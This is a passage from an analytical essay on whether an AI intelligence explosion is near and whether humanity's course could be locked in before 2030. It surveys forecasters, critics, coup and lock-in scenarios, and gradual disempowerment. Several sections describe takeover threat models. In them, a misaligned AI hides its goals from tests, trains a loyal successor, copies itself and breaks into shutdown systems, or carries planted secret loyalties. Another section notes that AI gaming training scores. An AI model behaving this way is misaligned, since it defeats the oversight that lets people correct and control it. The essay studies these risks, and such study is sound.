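Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Less than six weeks after he published his argument, METR published its report on the doubled pace at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues credited AI with a 1.7-fold speed-up. In the simplified loop, that means each improvement triggers about 0.41 of another, so the loop would have to be about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself. This is much closer to an explosion than Naam's estimate, but still short of one. However, the calculation treats the loop's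 strength as fixed, and people who expect an explosion think it will rise as AI takes over the steps that humans still do.

Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the benefit of reasoning training, which OpenAI got a year earlier. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If coding agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the industry's best models might now be improving at four times the original rate, but each company has doubled its pace only once. The reasoning-training explanation fits the public scores well, but it can't be tested against the evidence that persuaded METR, because Anthropic redacted most of that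 evidence.

### Naam's follow-up

METR's report did not change Naam's mind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published on 21 November, acknowledges METR's finding but calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that says it will soon double its pace of progress. Naam relies instead on OpenAI and Google because they have published more about how AI performs on their own staff's work.

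Naam asks how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. METR's public tests suggest several hours or more for recent models. For an untested model, people often estimate the figure from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how many times longer these estimates are than the ones Naam derives from the companies' own data.

| Source of the longer estimate | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
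|---|---|---|
| Index score of the same model | 33 times | 41 times |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Best model available on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The estimate for the best model was 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 gives about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

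These gaps are far larger than the one Redwood Research found, where AI's time horizon was two to three times shorter on company tasks than on METR's. Much of the difference probably comes from the required success rate, because Redwood's time horizon requires only a 50% success rate. Critics also told Naam that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15% of requests fail however capable the AI is, perhaps because nobody gave it access to the right files, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% fail this way, it can never reach 80%, even on the shortest tasks.

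The critics also argued that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case averages from its rivals would not show whether an explosion had begun. So Naam's figures are good evidence that METR's time horizons don't describe ordinary office work, but weaker evidence that the loop can't sustain itself, since AI might be unreliable at most of a company's work and still be very good at finding better training methods.

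Naam has said that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He asks for more data from inside the companies, so he should probably change his mind if Anthropic published what METR saw and it showed that AI was causing the acceleration. The same is true if each new model shortened the time to the next by more than the last one did, without a matching increase in chips and spending. A company that doubled its pace once and then stayed at the new pace would still fit his view.

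Even if Naam is right, AI may still become much more capable than people. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, suggests that people worried about AI safety spend too much time on the question.

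### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are often cited as the main alternative to the forecasters of 2027. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Many people have misunderstood the name. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, rather than a separate species of highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent beings. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and rejects the label of AI sceptic.

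The theory behind the view separates the invention of a technology from its application and its adoption. With electricity, invention meant discovering the principles of electromagnetism, and application meant designing lamps and motors. Adoption meant that households bought the lamps and factories reorganized around the motors, which took decades. Claims about AI can be wrong about any of these stages, and Narayanan makes a different argument about each.

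Narayanan says that no milestone a company reaches in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, but through a long process of adaptation. He thinks the bottlenecks to adoption lie outside the AI.

Narayanan uses software engineering as a precedent for how AI will be applied. In September 2026 he wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies. This had neither caused an explosion of new software nor made engineers obsolete, though people had expected both a year earlier. Teams released software moderately faster, but it was unclear whether users were better off, and the companies still needed people.

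On invention, Narayanan was responding to people who took a chart of how much of Anthropic's research AI now does as a sign of an approaching explosion. He replied that handing a task to AI is different from automating the task, which is different from automating a whole process, and that even a fully automated process might not produce faster progress. He expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but he expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, such as deciding which problem to work on next, and so to keep limiting the pace. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse if every researcher consults the same few models and gets similar ideas.

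These arguments are more convincing about how quickly AI will be adopted than about how quickly it will be invented. A hospital that wants to use a new AI system has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators. An AI company that finds a better training method can put it into its next model without asking any customers, so the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to how fast this cycle of improvement can run. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, a possibility he takes seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over". A reader could therefore accept nearly everything he says about jobs and the economy and still expect an intelligence explosion in 2027.

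This view has changed less than events have. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned readers of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* not to adopt their thesis just because GPT-5 had disappointed them, since one product should not change anyone's view of AI's whole course. By the same reasoning, one impressive product should not lead them to reject it. They describe their view and the superintelligence view as rival worldviews, each of which can look true by definition to the people who hold it. By September 2026, Narayanan was arguing that it would be better to regulate fully closed loops, with no people in them, than to limit computing power, because such a loop could end human control. He still expected no sudden break. He wrote this before METR's report, so he was not responding to the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic.

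His position can still be tested. The second-highest of the five automation levels on Anthropic's chart covers a rapidly growing share of the company's research, and Narayanan predicts no "phase change" as that share approaches 100%. If it reaches 100% and Anthropic's progress then becomes several times faster and keeps accelerating, he will have been wrong about invention. The highest level, which he takes to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was still at 0% in September. A rise would not by itself count against him, because he expects people to remain a bottleneck between tasks even when AI does every task. His claim about adoption would be wrong if, for example, AI replaced most of the workers in several large occupations within a year or two.

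### Patel's replies to his critics

Patel's essay on mathematics and AI research drew many objections. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published on 24 November, he answers them in conversation with his general manager, Max Farrens.

A reader called Jim, who used AI every day in his job, saw nothing like the progress Patel described and asked whether Patel had "a real job" where he did the same. Patel mostly agrees with Jim about the present. He says AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But GPT-6 also does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did, and Patel claims that AI which is unusually good at AI research will produce as much progress again in a single year. The resulting system could then edit the videos, even though the system that did the research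 could not.

This answers Jim well, because an AI could start an explosion by being useful at Anthropic, even if it was useless in Jim's office. It answers Erdil less completely, because the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 took vastly more chips and new kinds of data as well as research. To repeat that progress in a year, automated researchers would have to find improvements good enough to make up for the chips and data that companies couldn't add in that time.

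Patel had argued that AI is well suited to AI research because the results can be checked. Cindy Wu replied that someone first has to decide what to check. AI trained to raise a score often finds ways to do so without getting better at what the score was meant to measure. In Wu's view, most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that are hard to game in this way, and making the data and practice environments to go with them.

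Patel points to how well a model predicts unseen text as one measure, since it is easy to score and is what the first stage of training is meant to improve. He also suggests measures such as how many open mathematical problems a model can solve, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He argues that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, came out of work on translation but turned out to be good at generating images too.

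Patel cites a study he funded and carried out with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in this first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. Machine learning specialists do both jobs, so AI that automates their work would also automate much of the improvement in data.

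That answers Wu's objection for the first stage of training. But public datasets can't show how much the leading companies now depend on data from doctors, lawyers and other experts in the later stages. None of Patel's measures covers work such as managing people, where even experts may disagree for years about who did well. Wu's objection and Erdil's point about experience still apply there.

Another of Patel's measures is how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, which people do much faster than today's AI. This is a stricter test than Erdil's prediction that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027. His prediction could come true even if AI needs thousands of hours of practice on each game, and such an AI would still be unable to learn quickly from a little experience.

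## The case that the course will be settled before 2030

People can lose the power to change an outcome long before it arrives, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 might still think that events before 2030 will determine how it goes.

Kokotajlo made this argument in 2020, partly with people's careers in mind. Someone might correctly forecast an AI takeover in 2035 and spend the years until 2032 working towards a senior job from which to prevent it. If the last real chance to prevent it comes in 2029, they will get the job too late, even though their forecast was right. Toby Ord had already said much the same about threats to human survival in general, arguing that the time that matters is when people can still act rather than when the disaster happens.

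Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could be too late while people still seem to be in charge. In the first, a company keeps a superhuman AI confined because nobody knows how to make it safe, but competitors will soon release their own and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Only the company's own AI, which is equally unsafe, is strong enough to stop theirs. In the second, AI is still weak and narrow, but it makes so much money that nobody can win a political fight to slow it down, and safety research keeps falling further behind. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion. Rival factions use it until politics is so tribal that governments and AI companies ignore every warning about AI.

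Of the three examples, only the locked-up AI has to be superhuman. The other two could happen with AI much like that of 2026, so doubts about an intelligence explosion don't rule them out. But there are signs that neither has happened yet. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post viewed 170 million times, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Views don't measure political support, but a public that ignored warnings about AI probably wouldn't have viewed the post so many times.

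### AI that trains its successors

In the most discussed scenario for losing control of AI, an AI company automates its research until AI systems write the training data, grade the results and design the next model. If the AI doing this work hides goals that conflict with people's, it can train its successor to share them. The successor is more capable, so it is better at hiding those goals, and the people checking it understand less of what they see.

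*AI 2027* shows how early the decisive moment could come. In the darker of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, but the choice that leads to this comes in the autumn of 2027. The leading company finds signs that its best model is misaligned and keeps using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. That model then designs a successor loyal to it. Life seems to be getting better for most of the next two and a half years.

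*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why people might not notice an AI's bad behaviour in time. Companies have relied on human evaluators to spot bad behaviour and penalize it in training. This method stops working once the evaluators can't understand what the AI is doing. A company can withdraw a faulty model, but a model that behaves well until it has power may by then have made many copies of itself and broken into the systems designed to shut it down.

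Christiano told Patel that companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. He also thinks no current method, on its own, has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion, but this means relying on them before anyone knows whether they are trustworthy. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano's message is that pressing ahead as fast as possible carries a 50% chance of disaster.

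For this to settle the course by 2030, AI would have to be doing nearly all of the research by then, including the safety research. It would also have to hold goals that conflict with people's, hide them from every test, and know how to pass them on to a successor. The last condition gets less attention, but an AI that wants a loyal successor has the same unsolved problem as the company that built it. If it failed, the successor might pursue goals that neither the company nor the older AI wanted. That outcome wouldn't help people, but the risk of it gives a misaligned AI a reason to go slowly.

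Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that people must choose by 2030 at the latest whether to let AI systems increase their own power by training themselves (Booth, 2025). He called this the "ultimate risk". He expected the decision to come between 2027 and 2030, and thought it could start a beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when people lose control.

Kaplan's date is a deadline for deciding whether to let AI train its successors, and it becomes a point of no return only if people say yes and the result is bad. The date also depends on a forecast of AI's abilities, so if AI still can't train its successors in 2030, the deadline will be later. A more serious problem is that people may never make the decision. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads grew quickly during 2026, and nobody outside the company had a say. If that share reaches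 100% in the same way, people will have taken the risk Kaplan describes without deciding to.

### Theft of the models or the methods

Even a company that notices the danger may be unable to stop. Christiano argues that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. If China got either one during an intelligence explosion, the company could no longer slow down without letting China get ahead, even if it saw its own models going wrong.

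Recent break-ins suggest that security is poor. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security startup Hacktron got into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. In October, *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff's work chat service, through flaws in other companies' products. Neither break-in amounts to copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored in large files that a company can guard separately. Research secrets are harder to protect, because a better training method might fit into a few chat messages.

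How much theft matters depends on how long a delay safety requires. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So a company acting alone can delay for a few months at most before an American competitor passes it, even if nobody steals anything. If the American companies slowed down together, they could delay for up to a year before Chinese models caught up, but theft would take that time away.

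Theft is most likely to be decisive if safety work requires a delay of between a few months and a year. Companies might manage a delay of a few weeks despite a theft, and if safety takes many years, a one-year lead would be too short even without a theft. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects safety to take many years and concludes that making the risk very small probably requires an agreement with China.

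The date of the theft matters too, because at the present pace a model stolen in 2026 would be out of date within a year or so. To settle the outcome by 2030, a thief would have to steal a system that can automate AI research, at a time when a few months' lead equals years of ordinary progress, and would need enough chips to run it on a large scale. The companies' defences would also still have to be too weak to prevent the theft. Anthropic, at least, is working on its defences. Amodei wrote that it had put off training its next model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better.

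### A small group that uses AI to seize power

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants won't seize power for itself, but it could help its owner seize power. Solving the technical problem of controlling AI would therefore leave this danger in place, and might make it worse.

Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace people with AI that is loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that others use without knowing about it. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until they can stage a coup. According to Forethought, the most likely plotters are heads of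 state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

A small head start could be enough if growth keeps accelerating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple example with two economies on the same path, one of them a fixed time ahead. Under ordinary exponential growth, where the size of an economy at time *t* is e^*t*, an economy that is one unit of time ahead is always about 2.7 times as large as the other. Now suppose growth accelerates, so that size is e^(*t*²). The ratio between the two becomes

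e^((*t* + 1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t* + 1),

which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. The leader is still only one unit of time ahead, and if it did nothing with its advantage, the follower would reach any given size one unit later. But a country or company that is 150 times as strong as its rival may not let the rival get there.

Of the three methods, replacing an army with loyal machines is probably the slowest, because someone has to build the machines and the armed forces have to accept them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading company might build an automated army from scratch very quickly, but this assumes that industry is already growing explosively. A secret loyalty is useful only once the army or the government depends on the AI that contains it. Exclusive access could come soonest. It requires AI that is better than the top human experts at the skills that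 matter in a coup, and a period when only a few people can use it. Companies already have such periods, because they use new models internally before releasing them.

Davidson and colleagues propose that companies audit their AI for secret loyalties and share access to the best systems with several outside parties. They also propose that governments buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier. None of these measures needs a scientific breakthrough, so a coup of this kind by 2030 would also require companies and governments to neglect them.

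### Early rules that become hard to change

Automated research, theft or a coup could settle the outcome by 2030 only if AI by then were far more capable than it was in 2026. The chance that any of the three does so therefore can't be much higher than the chance that such AI arrives in time. Someone who agrees with Erdil that an intelligence explosion before 2029 is about 20% likely can't consistently think that one of the three will probably settle the outcome by then.

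Laws and institutions could limit people's options without any such AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that early decisions still shape the internet. These include TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data, and Section 230, a US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. AI agents will also need rules for who pays when an agent does harm, how to trace its actions to the person using it, and how people can prove online that they are human.

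However, a rule can last a long time without being locked in. Congress could repeal Section 230 next year if enough members wanted to. To be locked in, a rule has to take away either the power to change it or the reason to. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a rule that could do this, though they don't put it in these terms. If the law gave every copy of an AI a vote, most political power would go to whichever AI copied itself fastest. The copies could then vote down any attempt at repeal.

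Their other main example is space. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a country or company that captured the rest first could come to dominate everyone else without fighting a war or making anyone poorer. The historical parallel is Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. The modern Russian state is still powerful largely because of the land it inherited.

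Sharing the resources of space is the clearest case of a question that has to be settled early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions can't wait for a safe superintelligence to help with them, although many people who expect superintelligence would leave such questions until then. While nobody knows who will reach the resources of space first, every country has a reason to agree to share them, because it might be one of the losers. Once a country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree, and the others may be too weak to force it. A superintelligence that arrived after that could write an excellent treaty, but the leading country would not need to accept it.

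In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than people within the coming decade, and thought it likely that AI would match the whole human research effort within two decades. They don't set 2030 as the deadline, but they expect events to move quickly once AI matches human research. On their conservative assumptions, the following ten years would bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress at current rates, before allowing for delays from physical experiments. Even with those delays, they think a century's worth is likely. If so, decisions that governments would otherwise make about once a year would come up about once a month.

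Early rules are the least likely of these routes to settle the outcome by 2030. Governments would have about three years to adopt rules that are hard to repeal once in force, and no country is close to giving AI the vote or dividing up the solar system. An early rule might well shape the 2030s without settling the outcome.

### How an outcome could be made to last

A coup in 2029 would be terrible, but it would not settle the long-term future if people could undo it in 2040. People have usually managed to undo coups because rulers die, their successors want different things, their supporters desert them, or foreign powers defeat them.

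Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, that AI could remove all of these causes of change. They think AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that people or AI systems could do this if they wanted to, not that they will.

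The first requirement is to store the goals without error. Constitutions and scriptures last for centuries because people can copy the words exactly, but later readers disagree about what the words mean. An institution could instead store a complete AI model that understands the goals and ask it how the goals apply to each new case, somewhat as it would ask the founders if they were still available.

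Digital storage can be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a particular piece of data in a year. The owner keeps three copies and repairs them once a year by going with the majority. The piece then disappears only if at least two copies lose it in the same year. The chance of this is about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

With five copies, three would have to fail, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100 million. Each additional pair of copies cuts the chance by a factor of nearly 300, so even a very large file could last for an extremely long time at little cost.

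But a perfect record of the goals is useless if the AI systems doing the work stop following them. A system that learns on the job might drift from its goals, as people do. To prevent this, the institution could regularly replace its AI workers with fresh copies of the original model. It could also have several copies check and vote on every important decision, so that the others would outvote a copy that had drifted or been tampered with.

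The institution must also have no serious rival, because a stronger enemy could defeat it despite its internal loyalty. One country or company could reach this position by winning a race, or the major powers could create such an institution by agreement and give it the means to defend itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a smaller version, in which two countries program their automated armies to enforce a treaty. The treaty could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it.

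The checking is the weakest part of the argument. Majority voting works when errors are independent, as disk failures roughly are, but copies of one model all share the same flaws. An argument or a new situation that misled one copy would probably mislead the others, and the vote would confirm the mistake. The institution could use several different models to check one another, but they might disagree about what the goals are.

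The argument also assumes that the founders can make AI that reliably pursues the goals they choose, which nobody yet knows how to do. If they fail, the result may still be permanent, because a misaligned AI could use the same methods to preserve its own goals. The arrangement might not last if a rival survived or if the founders let their successors amend it.

The course would be settled by 2030 if one group, or one AI, had a lead by then that nobody could reverse, even if the whole system did not exist yet. But until machines can run the army, the power stations and the chip factories, whoever is in charge still depends on large numbers of people who can refuse to cooperate. A lead in 2030 would be final only if those people couldn't organize against it, or if machines replaced them before they tried.

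### Claims that it has already happened

Some people say we have already passed the threshold. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return, so his phrase, taken literally, means there is no way back.

Altman's evidence was about what AI could do and how many people used it. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, and that some scientists said AI had made them two or three times as productive. He also described AI's help with AI research as a "larval" version of recursive self-improvement. All of this could be true even if governments could still change course. Altman apparently thought people could still change it, because the same essay recommends solving the alignment problem first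 and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country.

In January 2026, Elon Musk posted "We have entered the Singularity" on X. He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had said he'd done more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Holz's experience is decent evidence that AI had become very useful to a skilled programmer, but it doesn't show whether people could still control AI. Altman and Musk also both run companies that benefit if people think rapid AI progress is inevitable.

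Coxon warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are right, the last chance to prevent it must come sooner, though Coxon's warning implies that there still is one. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Smith quotes Hubinger's own estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade", which runs until 2036.

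## The case that the course stays open, or was never open

People who doubt that events before 2030 will settle the outcome don't all think there is plenty of time. Some expect people to lose their influence over decades, with no single year when it becomes too late to prevent it. Others think people never had much choice about where technology would lead. And some point out that many generations have believed they were living at the decisive moment, though at most one can be right.

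### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilization without any person or AI trying to seize power, and without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

Voting and consumer choice help make economies and governments serve people, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems have always needed people. Companies pay workers, who spend their wages on things people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out. If AI replaced the workers and the soldiers, and AI systems passed ideas to one another, all of these limits would weaken. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

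Oil-rich states give some idea of the result. Their governments need little tax from their citizens and so have less reason to give those citizens a say. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

Taxing those companies and paying everybody an income would fix the economic problem, but it would make people depend on a state that had less reason to listen to them, because it would no longer need their taxes. Owning shares might not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

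People could grow richer for a while even as they lose control of the economy. Suppose the part of the economy that people control grows by 3% a year, while a part run by and for AI starts at a tenth of that size and grows by 30% a year. The two parts are the same size after about ten years. After 19 years, people control about a tenth of the economy, although their part is 75% bigger than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

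No year in that example stands out as the point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues list where any tipping points lie as an open research question. They think people can still intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work they discuss, does expect a threshold. In her account, damage builds up slowly until some event triggers a collapse.

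A gradual loss of human control need not be far off. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

The argument is weakest in explaining why people would let this go on for decades while they could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind competitors that didn't. That is a strong reason to expect one country's restrictions to fail, but a weaker one to expect an international agreement to fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment or political unrest might well interrupt it, and each interruption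 would give people another chance to change course.

### Which events could fix the long run

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to identify events that could shape the very long run. He looks for events that could easily have gone differently, with effects that would last about as long as civilization and that people could judge in advance to be good or bad.

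Institutions enforced by AI are one way the course could be settled, for the reasons Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman gave. MacAskill adds several other ways. Digital minds, or people with no limit on their lifespan, could stay in power indefinitely. Parents and companies might choose the values of the children and AI systems they create. A religious zealot might alter his own brain so that he could never doubt his faith. And if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever reaches them first could keep them.

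Almost none of this could happen by 2030. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures uncertainty using squared distances from the average. The standard deviation, which is closer to what people mean by a typical error, would fall by only about 18%, because the square root of two-thirds is about 0.82. So on MacAskill's estimate, most of the uncertainty about the long run would remain at the end of the century.

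But the same essay explains how the decisive step could come early. A world government that can hold power for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% chance of losing power at every step, it has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten steps, which cover about 10,000 years, and it will eventually fall. If it instead halves the risk at each step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

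The point of no return would then be the start of the process, long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks somebody could plausibly start such a process now. He suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may have done so, if the US reaches superintelligence first and builds the framers' liberal values into the institutions that follow. On this view, people in 2030 might not be able to tell whether the outcome was still open, because the same short-lived advantage could either fade or grow.

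### Whether people ever had a choice

Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, also thinks nobody can prevent it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way, and rejects the picture of humanity as a ship's captain choosing a course.

Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently at almost the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the US and Paul Héroult in France both found the process that the world now uses to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, although they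 had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues think AI follows the same pattern. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

This is good evidence that one inventor can't prevent an invention by giving up, since the world would have had Gray's telephone if Bell had quit. It is weaker evidence that whole societies can't prevent one, because nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray.

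Societies have held back some technologies. The US nearly gave up on nuclear power, and governments stopped human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, gas and dams could replace it. They add that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a serious advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation. They argue that restraint failed where a technology offered a large, quick advantage that nothing else could match. Many countries built nuclear weapons. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 1800s, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

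The rule is sensible and suggests that AI able to do any job will be very hard to hold back. But it is hard to test, because there are so few examples and both successes were explained afterwards. Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They treat delay as a minor exception, but their example from Mexico shows how much it can matter. If the Aztecs and the Spanish were on the same technological path, Spain was further along it, with steel weapons and ocean-going ships. That lead, together with smallpox and local allies, decided who ruled Mexico.

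Their other examples also show that a technology can be unavoidable while its consequences are not. Catholic monarchs tried to stop Protestantism by censoring the printing press and failed, but Spain, which also had presses, stayed Catholic. Perhaps somebody was bound to build an atomic bomb, but that wouldn't make it inevitable that no country would use one in war for the 80 years after 1945.

Even if AI will be able to do every job, the outcome isn't necessarily fixed. Full automation could leave people rich and free, ruled by whoever owns the machines, or dead. Barnett and colleagues expect it to go very well, with cures for disease and huge material wealth. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technological determinist, accepts that technology shapes societies but objects that Barnett and colleagues spend barely a paragraph and a half on why the result would be good. Drago, in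 *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can also influence the order in which technologies arrive, for example by developing protections before the dangers they protect against. Even if every society ends up with the same inventions, a vaccine can save more lives if it arrives before an engineered virus than if it arrives afterwards.

Barnett and colleagues also have a stake in the conclusion. They published their essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and ended it by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

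### Earlier predictions of the inevitable

Claims that technology must soon transform everything are much older than AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces them to the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling. He extended the pattern to technology in general and then to human thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

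People who expected progress to level off have also made the mistake of choosing a type of curve and treating it as a law of nature. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and concluded that it would settle at around 72%. In the US it has passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that knowing how AI works can't establish that it is bound to transform society. Anyone certain that it will must also be certain that machines can be truly intelligent, that long historical trends will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. This is a good objection to Barnett and colleagues' talk of inevitability. It doesn't apply to a forecaster who gives a 50% chance, which Fisher and Severini more or less accept. Some of the doubts they report look weaker now. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained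 on human behaviour won't do better than people, but OpenAI's system has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, in 88 hours.

Fisher and Severini's most useful point about whether the course will be settled before 2030 is that believing advanced AI is inevitable can make it so. A company that thinks its rivals will build superintelligence whatever it does has little reason to hold back. If every company thinks this, they all race, and each can point to the others as proof. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

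Barnett and colleagues could answer that the belief is correct, because whoever builds the AI will get rich whatever anyone believes. That is true of the profits, but companies and governments also race because they fear one another, and they would have less reason to race if each could check that the others had stopped.

### How likely is it that this period is decisive?

MacAskill used to be the best-known critic of the idea that we live at "the hinge of history", a phrase from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then, not counting money they invest for later. MacAskill defined the hinge claim as the view that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilization that goes on to settle the stars.

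MacAskill's main objection was statistical. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is, before any evidence, one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion to come, it is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, you would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill estimates that a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about three. The arguments about AI are informal, and he thought it far more likely that they contained a mistake than that the claim was true.

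He found an old example of the mistake he meant. The philosopher Li Si told the ruler of Qin that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin unified China in 221 BC, but its dynasty fell about 15 years later.

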